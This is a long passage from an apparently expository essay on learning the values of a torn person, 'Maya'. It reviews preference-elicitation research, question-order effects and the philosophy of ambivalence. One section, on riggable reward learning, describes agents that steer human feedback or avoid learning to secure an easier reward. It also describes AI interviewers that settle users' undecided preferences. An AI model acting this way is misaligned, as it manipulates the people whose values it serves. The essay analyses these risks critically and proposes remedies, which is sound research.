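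This leads the method to select pairs on which the objectives conflict. If helpfulness favors one answer and harmlessness the other, the model's preference can match only one of them, so the model can still learn from at least one of the two questions. Between 29 and 80 percent of the selected pairs conflicted, depending on the dataset and the round of training. Other researchers often filter out such pairs as harmful. When Vu and colleagues did so, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. With the same budget of 1,800 labels, their method also got a higher average reward than random selection in all nine, though some of the gains were small.

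Automated reward models supplied the labels in these experiments, so every question had a settled answer. Training weighted the objectives equally. The method is a good way to fill in Maya's two columns, but it can't determine how she would trade one for the other.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows what a learner misses if it asks about objectives only in isolation. It describes a robot that learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected something. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but largely ignore how close it passes to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about people, and chooses questions to fill that gap. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

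In simulations, starting from this corrected belief improved the reward after five questions by an average of 13 percent over standard active learning, and by up to 30.8 percent. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected belief and the explanations improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together.

But the simulations also showed a drawback of directing attention to one feature. When researchers added the explanations to standard active learning, the robot eventually did worse than without them, partly because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without help. The method assumes one true set of weights, and the study gave participants the goals to teach. A person who is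 unsure how to balance her own goals would have even more reason to object to being directed to one feature.

### Asking about trade-offs

To learn how Maya balances career and family, the learner can change the options until one of them is clearly better to her. Suppose the employer abroad would pay for a carer, which raises the family score of going from 0 to 5. With linear weights, she should prefer this offer to staying if her weight on career is above one third:

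$$10w + 5(1-w) > 10(1-w) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The learner can also make staying more attractive. Suppose a promotion at home would raise the career score of staying from 0 to 5. She should then go only if her weight on career is above two thirds. If she accepts the job with the carer but chooses the promotion over the job without the carer, her weight lies between one third and two thirds. Neither question requires her to settle the original dilemma. At a weight of one half, the better option in each question leads by 2.5 points, whereas going and staying tie in the original dilemma.

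The learner could narrow the range further by offering smaller improvements, but each question would then be closer to the dilemma. If Maya starts to hesitate, the learner has to decide whether she needs more time or has reached a range where she has no settled trade-off, and it would help if she could say which.

### Asking whether the options can be compared

Allowing an extra reply can tell the learner more than several forced answers. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to "career", "family" and "holds both". A forced choice between going and staying yields 0.48 bits on average. If Maya can also reply "I can't compare these", and each hypothesis gives its own reply a probability of 95 percent and splits the rest between the other two, the same question yields 1.25 bits. A single "I can't compare these" would make the learner 95 percent sure that she holds both.

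Flanigan and Si tested this idea in simulations in which people compared candidates for a benefit, such as a kidney, on five features. The simulations used 40 sets of weights for these features, and the learner chose its questions by information gain. When people who were torn or indifferent were forced to answer in ways the learner's model didn't account for, such as choosing at random or following one favorite feature, the learner's results were much worse on some measures and slightly worse on others. When people could report indecision, the learner needed considerably fewer questions, even if a single reply covered both conflict and indifference. However, the learner was given the five features in advance, and in most tests it was also given how readily each person became undecided.

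People show signs of indecision when they compare patients. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from a study of kidney allocation, each with three comparisons. In 18 of the interviews, the participant hedged, went back and forth or showed some other sign of difficulty at least once. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between a parent with ten years to live and a childless patient with twenty.

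The extra reply needs careful wording. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports a small study showing that indecision doesn't simply mean a wish to flip a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tried several wordings on language models, including "Flip a coin", "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The learner's next step would depend on why Maya is undecided. If she finds the options too similar, the learner can drop the question. If she needs more information, it can look for the missing facts. If she cares deeply about both sides, it should ask about trade-offs or stop asking.

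Some values don't show up in comparisons at all, however the learner words the replies. Flanigan and Si give the example of a rule that assigns a benefit to one of two people in each of two situations. Someone wants above all for each person to get one, but also slightly prefers a family member. A question about one situation cannot reveal the wish for an equal split, because the fair choice depends on what happens in the other. Only the slight preference affects the answer, so the learner concludes that the family member should always get the benefit. Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of such data would reveal how much the person cares about equality. They propose asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices.

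### When each answer comes from a different reward

*Mixture models* offer another way to avoid assuming one reward. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, assume that there are several reward functions and that each answer comes from one of them:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_m \alpha_m\,P(\text{answer} \mid R_m)$$

The share $\alpha_m$ is the proportion of answers that come from reward $R_m$. Like a weight, it can stay at one half no matter how many answers Maya gives, so this learner doesn't have to converge on a single reward.

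A learner trying to recover two rewards needs richer answers than pairwise comparisons. Suppose Maya ranks her three original options purely by career half of the time and purely by family the other half. In separate comparisons, each option then beats each of the others 50 percent of the time, just as if she found all three equally good. But if she ranks all three at once, she gives only two of the six possible orders (going, Halfway, staying, and the reverse), while someone who found them equally good would give all six equally often. Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank several options at once. Their theorem guarantees that a learner can recover two rewards, given enough data, if each question has at least six options. Maya has only four, counting Go-plus, so the learner would have to invent at least two more for the guarantee to apply.

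One test used 100 simulated pairs of rewards, with 15 random ranking questions about each pair. The two-reward model's error fell as answers came in. A single-reward model did not improve in this way, and it did worst when the two rewards were far apart. Choosing questions by information gain took less data than choosing them at random to predict new answers equally well: about 35 percent less in a simulated moon landing and about 25 percent less in a task where a robot put a banana on a shelf. Studies with real participants found reductions of about 35 and 10 percent.

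Myers and colleagues call the reward functions "experts", which suggests different people, but they also mention a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. Their two user studies cover both cases. In the banana study, two people with different preferences took turns at random. In the landing study, one person answered every question and was told each time either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The learner never saw these instructions. So a single person can supply both rewards, though the person in this study always knew which one applied.

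This design cannot represent Maya feeling both pulls while she answers a single question. The model gives her a settled ranking each time, and only the choice of ranking varies. Halfway would never come first, because neither of her sides prefers it. The learner must also be given the number of rewards, or try several numbers and keep the one that fits best. If it finds two columns and their shares, it can pass them to a rule that allows compromise, though the share of answers from each side may not be the weight Maya would choose to give that side.

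### When random questions do as well or better

A learner that chooses its questions uses its model of the person both to interpret the answers and to decide what to ask next. If the model is wrong, using it to choose questions can add to the error. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) with simulated people who chose between pairs of cases, as in questions about which patient should get a kidney. Most of these people scored each case by adding up its weighted features. The researchers compared random questions with two active methods, one of which used information gain, and measured how well each learner predicted 1,000 new choices.

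They modeled inconsistent answers in two ways. In the first, the person had fixed weights but made errors, most often when two cases were close. Choosing questions by information gain then worked better than choosing them at random, after as few as 20 questions even when the errors were fairly large. In the second, the person drew new weights for every question, much like the person in Lemma 4, and the advantage disappeared at almost every level of variation. One likely reason is that the learner treats variation in the weights as ordinary error and chooses the comparisons that depend most on the weights, which are also the ones where this variation changes the answer most.

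The active methods sometimes did worse when people changed their minds. With five features, the information-gain learner recovered and overtook random questions within 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50-question session. They had chosen their questions to refine an estimate of the person's preferences that was now out of date. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, so a change of mind affects them less.

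A learner can also fail if it assumes the wrong model of how people combine features. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, while the learner assumed a weighted sum. When there were few features, active methods did about as well as random questions, or worse. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving more weight to recent answers or letting the learner use more kinds of model, but these mostly require designers to know which problems to expect.

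If a learner isn't sure whether Maya is torn, it would be sensible to include some random questions. They are less efficient if its model is right, but they can reveal that the model is wrong. A learner that asks only "Go or Stay?" might never see how differently she answers "Go-plus or Go?", because its formula assigns that question no value.

### Letting the person answer in words

Language models have made it practical to ask open questions and use the replies. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4, a model from 2023, to interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases. They call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In different versions, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for people to judge. They told it to ask informative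 questions that were easy to answer, but it didn't calculate information gain.

The study compared the interviews with other methods, including one in which people wrote down their own preferences, using 388 participants across three tasks. Open questions led to better predictions than the other methods for recommending articles and judging whether email addresses were valid. In the moral task, which asked when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, open questions did about as well as people's own written descriptions. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

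Maya's learner could ask her an open question, such as what makes the decision hard. She might reply that she wants the job but is afraid of failing her father. Her answer would show that she has at least two objectives and what to call them. Drago and colleagues showed that a learner cannot fully work this out from comparisons. She might also mention a third objective that nobody had thought to score.

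GATE doesn't take advantage of this. Li and colleagues represent each person by a function that gives one output for each case, and they score the language model by the probability it assigns to the person's actual answer. In the bread task, someone who thought a theft both wrong and excusable still had to mark it as acceptable or not. The interview could record both views, but the score depended only on how well the model predicted the mark.

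## How can questions end a conflict the person had not settled?

The learners in the previous section estimate Maya's state on the assumption that asking her questions doesn't change it, but a real interview might. If an assistant spends five minutes asking her about the new job and what she hopes to achieve there, she may start the conversation torn and end it wanting to go.

*Collapse in the person* happens when someone settles on one side because of how the learner asked its questions. In collapse in the model, the learner instead becomes confident while Maya is still torn, and a better model could correct the error. After collapse in the person, the learner is right about Maya, who now says "go" however it asks and prefers Go-plus to staying. Her conflict is over, and nothing in her present answers shows that the questions ended it.

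### Ten answers to a loaded question

One-sided wording can hide a conflict without ending it. Suppose the learner asks Maya ten times, "Will you take the chance you have worked for, or let it pass?" She is still torn, but the wording brings her career to mind, and she answers "go" 95 percent of the time. The chance that all ten answers are "go" is then about 60 percent.

The learner with the "holds both" hypothesis expects a torn person to give each answer half the time. If it doesn't account for how it worded the question, ten identical answers favor "career" over "holds both" by about 600 to 1, just as they would after a neutral question. But with this wording, a torn Maya was as likely to say "go" as a Maya who cares only about her career, so the ten answers don't favor either hypothesis.

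A weaker push toward "go" has a similar effect. The learner assigns "career" a higher probability than "holds both" after eight or more "go" answers. If the wording makes her say "go" 80 percent of the time, she gives that many in 68 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent when the question is neutral.

The learner can avoid this mistake by wording five of the questions to favor going and five to favor staying. If Maya follows the wording each time, her answers split evenly, and a learner that allows for the effect of wording favors "holds both" over "career" by about 2.5 million to 1. This works only while she is still torn. If the first few questions have already persuaded her to go, she will say "go" to both versions.

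### The child who asks one parent

A learner could also have an incentive to steer a person. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. The person's feedback determines what will count as success for such an agent, so the agent can gain by influencing that feedback.

The main example is a child choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The child asks one parent which to pursue, and the answer settles the matter. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". How far the child can steer the answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what it knows about the parents.

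| What the child knows | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the learner's actions only help it discover those facts. Writing $\mu$ for a possible world and $h$ for the record of everything the learner did and observed, this means

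$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The learner's actions appear only in the last term, which is the probability of each world given the record. When the parents agree, the child is in one of two worlds and can learn which by asking either parent.

A process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions cannot change its expected result, which is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the learner might end up with. Otherwise, it is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the case of independent answers shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the child cannot change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about that world settles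 it beforehand.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two rewards, so that it earns one if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

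In the third case, the child knows that the parents disagree. It asks the mother, hears "banker" and earns 10, whereas the father's answer would have earned it 1. The child knew both answers beforehand, so it has learned nothing and has in effect chosen its own reward. Even if asking the mother reduced its reward by 1 point under either career, the child would still ask her and end up with 9. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this kind of waste, in which an agent picks a course that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn, never happens with an unriggable process. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the rewards makes it happen.

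The researchers also trained two agents on a small grid with money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father stood closer than the mother. One agent used the child's rule, and the other used a corrected rule under which the right career was whatever the mother would have said. The researchers scored both agents by the corrected rule.

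| What the parents would say | What the first agent did | Its score | Score with the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother for an answer it already knew, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked neither and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asked the father because he was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row shows an agent that avoids learning. As long as it didn't ask, its rule treated both careers as equally likely, so the money counted for half of 10 and the agent scored 4.9 by its own measure. Asking would have changed its goal to the doctor's reward, which was worth much less.

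### Two parents in one person

The parents in Armstrong and colleagues' example are two people, but the example can also apply to two sides of one person. Maya's learner can ask what she has worked for all these years or who will take her father to the hospital. Suppose each question brings out one side of her, that side answers for itself, and the learner takes her answer as final. The learner is then like the child who knows that its parents disagree.

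With Maya's original options, the learner would have no reason to prefer one question over the other, because the best outcome for her career and the best for her family are both worth 10. Once the employer offers Go-plus, the best outcome for her career is worth 11, while the best for her family is still worth 10. The learner now gains a point by asking about her work, and would ask even if the conversation lowered both scores by half a point. It chooses that question because her career has become slightly easier to satisfy, not because her career matters more to her.

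The assistance games described earlier don't have this problem in theory. The human's reward is fixed before the first question, so the learner can only discover it and gains nothing by asking a loaded question that reveals nothing. The danger comes from systems that treat whatever the person says at the end as the goal and choose their questions to increase the resulting reward. A similar danger arises when developers score a system by how well it predicts people's answers. While Maya is torn and answers as if by coin toss, a system can predict her answers only half the time, but it could predict them 95 percent of the time once she has settled. If developers train the system on that score, and its questions can settle people, training will favor questions that settle them.

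### What she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on something the agent cannot change. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what that reward is. An agent told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. An agent told to maximize the reward that *would* have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by writing a new note.

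To apply this idea to any learning process, designers choose a default way of behaving, $\pi_0$. In each possible world, the probability of a reward function is then the probability that the process would have arrived at it under the default:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. For Maya, the default might be an interview that gives equal time to her career and her father. The learner would try to predict what Maya would say at the end of it. Loaded questions wouldn't help the learner, because they wouldn't change that answer.

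The remedy assumes that the designers can choose a good default. This choice matters because making the mother the default gave the father no say. The remedy also assumes that the learner can predict a conversation that never takes place, so nobody can check the prediction against what Maya actually says. Holding a balanced interview would be the simplest way to find out what she would say after one.

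Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely and in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This requirement conflicts with letting Maya correct the learner as she goes along. And if she is evenly torn, the remedy would keep the learner from choosing a side for her but wouldn't resolve her conflict, and the balanced interview might itself end in a coin toss.

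### How far order and wording move answers

People's answers do depend on how others ask. The online essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* illustrates this with an American survey from the early Cold War about whether each side should let the other's journalists report freely. It gives these shares in favor:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists in the United States | 36% | 73% |
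| American journalists in the Soviet Union | 90% | 66% |

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace the result to a 1948 experiment that Hyman and Sheatsley published in 1950. They report 37 and 73 percent for the question about communist journalists. The 36-point gap means that, sampling error aside, at least 36 percent of people would have answered differently if asked the questions in the other order.

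The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just said that the Soviet Union should admit American reporters see that fairness requires the same in return, while people who are asked about communist reporters first think mainly of communism. Stark and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only if people accept the norm, feel differently about the two parties, and don't think of fairness until the second question. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller.

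Stark and colleagues tested a similar pair of questions, about whether businesses and labor unions may contribute to political campaigns, as part of a project with 25,640 participants in 12 countries. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where people favored one group over the other as the theory requires, support for business contributions was about four to six points higher when that question came second. Order effects recur across countries, but they are often much smaller than the 1948 effect.

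The averages can also hide larger effects. In *Conditional Order Effects*, Smith (1982) found that an earlier question's effect often depends on how the person answered it. Asking about Russian reporters first reduced support for American reporters only among people who had opposed the Russians, though the comparison is imperfect because the order also changed who opposed them. In two other surveys, the effect ran in opposite directions among people who gave opposite extreme answers to the earlier question, so the average understated how many people the order had moved.

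In those two surveys, the order effect was largest among people in the middle. Smith suspected many of them had no real opinion and were answering at random. He found only one sign of this, a higher rate of non-voting in one survey, and called the explanation plausible but unproven. Some people in the middle may instead have been torn.

In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) explain why torn people would be easy to sway. In their account, a person answers by interpreting the question, recalling relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgment and choosing a reply. Most people recall only some of their beliefs about an issue, and earlier questions make some easier to recall than others. This can change the answer only if the person's beliefs conflict, because otherwise any selection would give the same answer.

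Suppose Maya has five reasons to go and five to stay. She recalls a reason three times, possibly the same one more than once, and gives the answer that most of them favor. With a neutral question, she says "go" half the time. If the wording makes each reason to go twice as likely to come to mind as each reason to stay, she says "go" 74 percent of the time. For someone with one reason to go and nine to stay, the same wording raises the share of "go" answers only from 3 to 9 percent.

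In support of this pattern, Tourangeau and Rasinski found that people with mixed views were the most sensitive to wording. They also expect smaller effects among people who know and care a lot about an issue, because such people recall their beliefs more thoroughly. Maya is both torn and deeply involved, so we can't tell from the surveys how easily a question would move her. Thinking longer might not protect her, at least at first, because the next few reasons she thinks of may resemble the ones the question brought to mind.

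Wording can matter in reward learning too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and had them compare pairs of short paths. Training a system on such comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

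The researchers wanted the second question to make people add up the points on each path, and the third to make them judge how close each path came to the best possible play. Both questions moved answers in the intended direction, but the effects were small and only the first was statistically significant. Each group had nine people. In a follow-up with an element of chance, the researchers reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither had a significant intended effect, but the new question significantly moved answers toward a rule it wasn't meant to encourage. In the original game, showing people the relevant totals or training them to do the calculation worked much better.

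Everyone in these experiments learned the same scoring rules, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the experiments change how people express their underlying reward but not the reward itself. They want people's answers to fit the learning algorithm's model of how people choose, which should make the learned reward more accurate if the person has a single reward. For a torn person, the same technique could remove the evidence of conflict. If an interface showed Maya one total score for each option, she might choose the higher one, and her answers would fit a one-reward model very well.

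### Preferences that form while people answer

Sometimes a person may have no settled preference for the wording to distort. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5 percent were in favor, compared with 12.5 percent after unrelated questions. Many of the extra supporters probably formed their opinion during the survey.

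The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff is closely associated with the view that asking people for their values helps to create them. Tourangeau and Rasinski summarize a 1980 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein as saying that people don't always have well-formed opinions, and that when they don't, subtle differences in how someone poses a problem can affect the preferences they express. This is a stronger claim than that questions distort answers, because an answer can be distorted only if the person already had a preference.

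It also creates a problem for the ideal of an uninfluenceable learner. If Maya had no preference before the interview, the learner has no earlier fact to discover. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that when values depend on accidents such as which question came first, a capable agent can manipulate them by controlling those details. But an agent that ignores all such values may be left with values too incomplete to act on. The essay concludes that somebody has to choose how to fill the gaps, and that this choice is a value judgment.

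Answering may shape a preference even when every question is neutral. Psychologists use the term *choice-induced preference change* for cases where people come to like an option more because they chose it. Suppose Maya's first answer is a coin toss, but each answer makes her more likely to repeat it. After $g$ answers of "go" and $s$ of "stay", the probability that she next says "go" is

$$P(\text{go}) = \frac{g+1}{g+s+2}$$

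If her first answer is "go", the chance that her second is also "go" rises to two thirds, and after two "go" answers the chance of a third rises to three quarters. Her first ten answers are all the same 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for a fair coin. Over a long series, her share of "go" answers settles at a level that depends on chance in the early answers.

Another person might have entered the interview with a fixed tendency to say "go" that her answers do not change. If the learner starts out considering every value of that tendency from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, every possible sequence of answers has the same probability for both people. A learner that only records answers to a repeated question therefore cannot tell whether it uncovered a leaning or produced one. A rise in people's liking for an option after they choose it does not settle this either, since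 the choice may have revealed a liking that an earlier rating missed.

Tourangeau and Rasinski note that an earlier question can have a lasting effect if it leads someone to apply a norm that hadn't seemed relevant before. They cite Rokeach (1975), who reported long-term changes in attitudes and behavior after confronting people with discrepancies among their own values. An interviewer would be doing much the same thing by asking Maya how she could call herself a devoted daughter and still consider leaving.

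### Counseling that favors one side

Some counselors use *motivational interviewing* to try to strengthen people's motivation to change by helping them explore and resolve mixed feelings. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes its main techniques as open questions, affirmations, summaries and reflective listening, in which the counselor restates what the person has said. The counselor listens attentively but favors change. A neutral counselor would instead weigh the pros and cons evenly and let the person decide either way.

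Bak and colleagues built a chatbot called CounselLLM by giving an open language model a counselor's role and examples of this method. They tested it on 24 people who intended to eat better within six months but not within the next 30 days. Each person had one conversation of about ten minutes with CounselLLM and another with the same model without the counseling instructions.

After conversations with both CounselLLM and the ordinary chatbot, people stated a stronger intention to change their diet immediately. The increase was significantly larger after CounselLLM. Their knowledge about diet and their views of the risks, benefits and obstacles did not change significantly. The researchers also classified people's statements during the conversations. In the first third of the CounselLLM conversations, they counted 4 statements against change and 11 in favor. In the last third, they counted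 19 statements of commitment and none against change. With the ordinary chatbot, statements against change rose from 11 to 20.

One participant said that a question about the kind of person they wanted to be "pushed me to realize I need to take this more seriously." They may have discovered what they already thought or given way to pressure, and the ratings don't show which. Participants saw the obstacles as just as large as before, so new information probably didn't change their intentions. Bak and colleagues attribute the change to reflection on personal values. But the chatbot also offered more affirmations as the conversation went on, and people may have stopped voicing their doubts without losing them. The researchers measured intentions only immediately before and after each conversation, so we don't know whether the new intentions lasted.

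The method is easier to defend for diet than for Maya's decision. The participants had already said they wanted to eat better, so the chatbot was helping them pursue their own goal. Maya has not chosen, so an assistant that used these techniques on her would first have to decide whether "change" meant going abroad or giving up the idea. Ten minutes of affirming one set of reasons could then settle her choice.

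### Telling help from steering

A good learner can change someone's mind by asking questions that help them work out what they think. If the learner asks Maya whether she would still be torn about a job that lasted only two years, she might realize that her real fear is of never coming back. She would then have ended the conflict herself, using a distinction she considers relevant.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. The paper cites Fischhoff's later work for the claim that, in new situations, reflection turns people's underlying values into concrete preferences. The system shows a person examples of an agent's behavior and asks for comments. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on, suggests others to consider, and prompts the person to explain why each does or doesn't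 matter.

In two studies by Blair and colleagues, with 30 participants in all, people used the system to define respectful behavior in a simulated orchard or to say what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The system predicted their judgments 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. However, participants made those judgments after the dialogue, so they could have become easier to predict either because it helped them find their own standards or because they adopted the standards the system suggested.

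To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign people with similar dilemmas to discuss either career or family first. If 70 percent choose to go after starting with career and 30 percent after starting with family, then the order decided the outcome for at least 40 percent of them. This directly tests whether the process is riggable, because it measures how far the result depends on what the learner does. Smith found that effects can run in opposite directions, so they could cancel out, and a difference of zero wouldn't prove that the order was harmless.

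A variant of this test can separate the two people whose answers looked identical. The learner first asks a question loaded strongly enough to determine the answer, choosing the direction at random, and then asks a neutral question. If answering creates the leaning, people pushed toward "go" will answer "go" to the neutral question two thirds of the time, compared with one third for people pushed toward "stay". If everyone had a fixed tendency beforehand, both groups will say "go" half the time on average. About 35 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large.

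Randomizing the order of topics is a good way to detect steering, but it does little to prevent it. It would stop the learner from favoring one side across many users, but Maya has only one interview, and whichever topic came first could still settle her decision.

For a single person, the learner can ask again later. If Maya is torn again a month after saying "go", the interview had only a passing effect. If she still says "go", the change has lasted, but that doesn't prove that the interview helped her, because the changes Rokeach produced by confronting people also lasted. The second answer would be more informative if, in the meantime, she had heard the best case for staying, presented as sympathetically as the case for going.

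The learner could also tell Maya how its questions might have influenced her. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a study in which the weather affected people's ratings of their satisfaction with life until the researchers drew their attention to the weather. If Maya loses her confidence when she hears that the interview began with ten minutes on her career, the order of the questions probably produced much of that confidence. If she still wants to go, the learner can ask what changed her mind. A reason she can name, such as the length of the contract, is better evidence that the questions helped than a general feeling of clarity, although people can also invent reasons afterwards.

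Even if Maya passes all these tests, she might have settled on staying, or not settled at all, if nobody had interviewed her. Researchers cannot determine this from her answers. To estimate how often interviews change the outcome, they would need a comparison group of people with similar dilemmas who get the same amount of time to think but no questions.

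## Is there good reason to leave ambivalence unresolved?

If a month of questions leaves Maya sure that she wants to go, the questions may have helped her. She would sleep better and could give the new job her full attention. But she might also have stopped seeing something true about her situation. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh those benefits against that loss, and designers of value learners take a side even if they don't mean to.

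Philosophers use *ambivalence* for people who care a great deal in both directions, though in everyday speech it can mean not caring much either way. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, call someone ambivalent if they want something to happen, also want it not to happen, and judge neither outcome better. Unlike Maya, a recovering addict who craves a drug but judges it best to abstain has taken a side, so she isn't ambivalent in this sense.

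### The case for being wholehearted

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, starts from people's ability to step back from their desires and judge them. In his view, a desire gives someone a reason to act only if she accepts it as her own. He imagines a father who loves his son and suddenly feels an urge to kill him. Because the father rejects the urge, Frankfurt thinks he has no reason at all to kill his son, and that it would be absurd to say he has a weak reason outweighed by stronger ones.

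Someone is *wholehearted* when she accepts the desire that moves her and has no higher-order desire opposing it. For Frankfurt, having a free will means having this unanimity. He suggests that Spinoza called such self-acceptance the highest good because it repairs the division that self-reflection creates. Wholeheartedness doesn't guarantee a good life, since a wholehearted person can still suffer and fail. It also doesn't require the rejected feeling to disappear, so a wholehearted Maya could take the job and still miss her father.

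Frankfurt's sharpest criticisms of ambivalence come from other works, and Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* quotes and answers them one by one. Frankfurt calls ambivalence "a disease of the will." His main argument about agency is that a divided will pushes a person in contrary directions and so cannot guide her. Maya, for example, might accept the post, fly home every other weekend, and serve both her employer and her father badly. He also compares ambivalence to holding contradictory beliefs. Just as someone who believes a claim and its denial must be wrong about one of them, someone who wants a thing and its opposite must fail to get one of them.

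Frankfurt also holds that until an ambivalent person takes a side, there is no definite truth about what she wants. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, quotes him as saying that such a person doesn't prefer either alternative and doesn't like them equally, which means that the alternatives are incomparable for her. So Frankfurt thinks Maya would be better off with an undivided will, but not that she already has one. A designer could share his ideal and still reject the one-reward reading, because the learner's posterior would describe a ranking that Maya hasn't formed yet.

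Frankfurt's lectures give the one-reward reading more support. He writes that people often misjudge their own motives, and that the truth about someone's will doesn't depend on what she thinks it is. If she loves both worldly success and peace of mind, learning more about each will often show her which she cares about more. But he concedes in a footnote that some conflicts within a person may be irreducible. Such a person can only cut one part of herself off from the other or live with the turmoil.

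### The case for staying torn

Feldman and Hazlett ask whether wholeheartedness is more reliably good for a person's well-being than ambivalence. A few odd exceptions wouldn't refute that claim, so they look for common kinds of case in which a person does better by staying ambivalent. They compare such cases to Britain, where people drive on the left, which is a substantial exception to the rule that keeping right is safer on most of the world's roads.

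Feldman and Hazlett's main case is John, who grew up in an Inuit community and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he comes to care just as deeply about animals. Home one summer, he both wants to join the hunt and wants not to. Feldman and Hazlett give three reasons to doubt that he would be better off wholehearted. First, the value he rejected might linger as an unwelcome feeling, which could hurt more than being torn. Second, giving up either value would betray something he believes in, since he thinks the wholehearted hunters and the wholehearted activists are each missing something. Third, caring about both is a large part of who he is.

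The second reason seems the strongest, and Feldman and Hazlett develop it with the example of whether to have a child. Having a child would be good in some ways, and so would not having one. Both options can be good even though they can't both be best. If it is fitting to want whatever is good, it is fitting to want both. This also weakens the comparison between ambivalence and contradictory beliefs. When two beliefs contradict each other, one must be false, but two opposed desires can each be for something that really is good.

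Coates, in *In praise of ambivalence*, describes ambivalence as a conflict that we feel we cannot resolve without significant loss. If John resolved his, he would lose sight of a real good. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, also criticizes the ideal of a mind without conflict and the claims that conflict impairs agency and undermines well-being.

As for agency, Feldman and Hazlett point out that ambivalent people can still deliberate and choose. John can weigh the pros and cons and join the hunt without concluding that tradition matters more than whales. His action won't express a single coherent will, but they see no reason this should make his life worse.

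This reply works well for a single act, such as signing Maya's contract, but less well for the years that follow, when she could lose a lot by reopening the question every week. Feldman and Hazlett also discuss a man who is affectionate toward his boyfriend one day and cold the next, and suggest this is mainly a problem for the boyfriend. But if Maya's father never knows whether she is coming home, his distress is also her problem, because she loves him.

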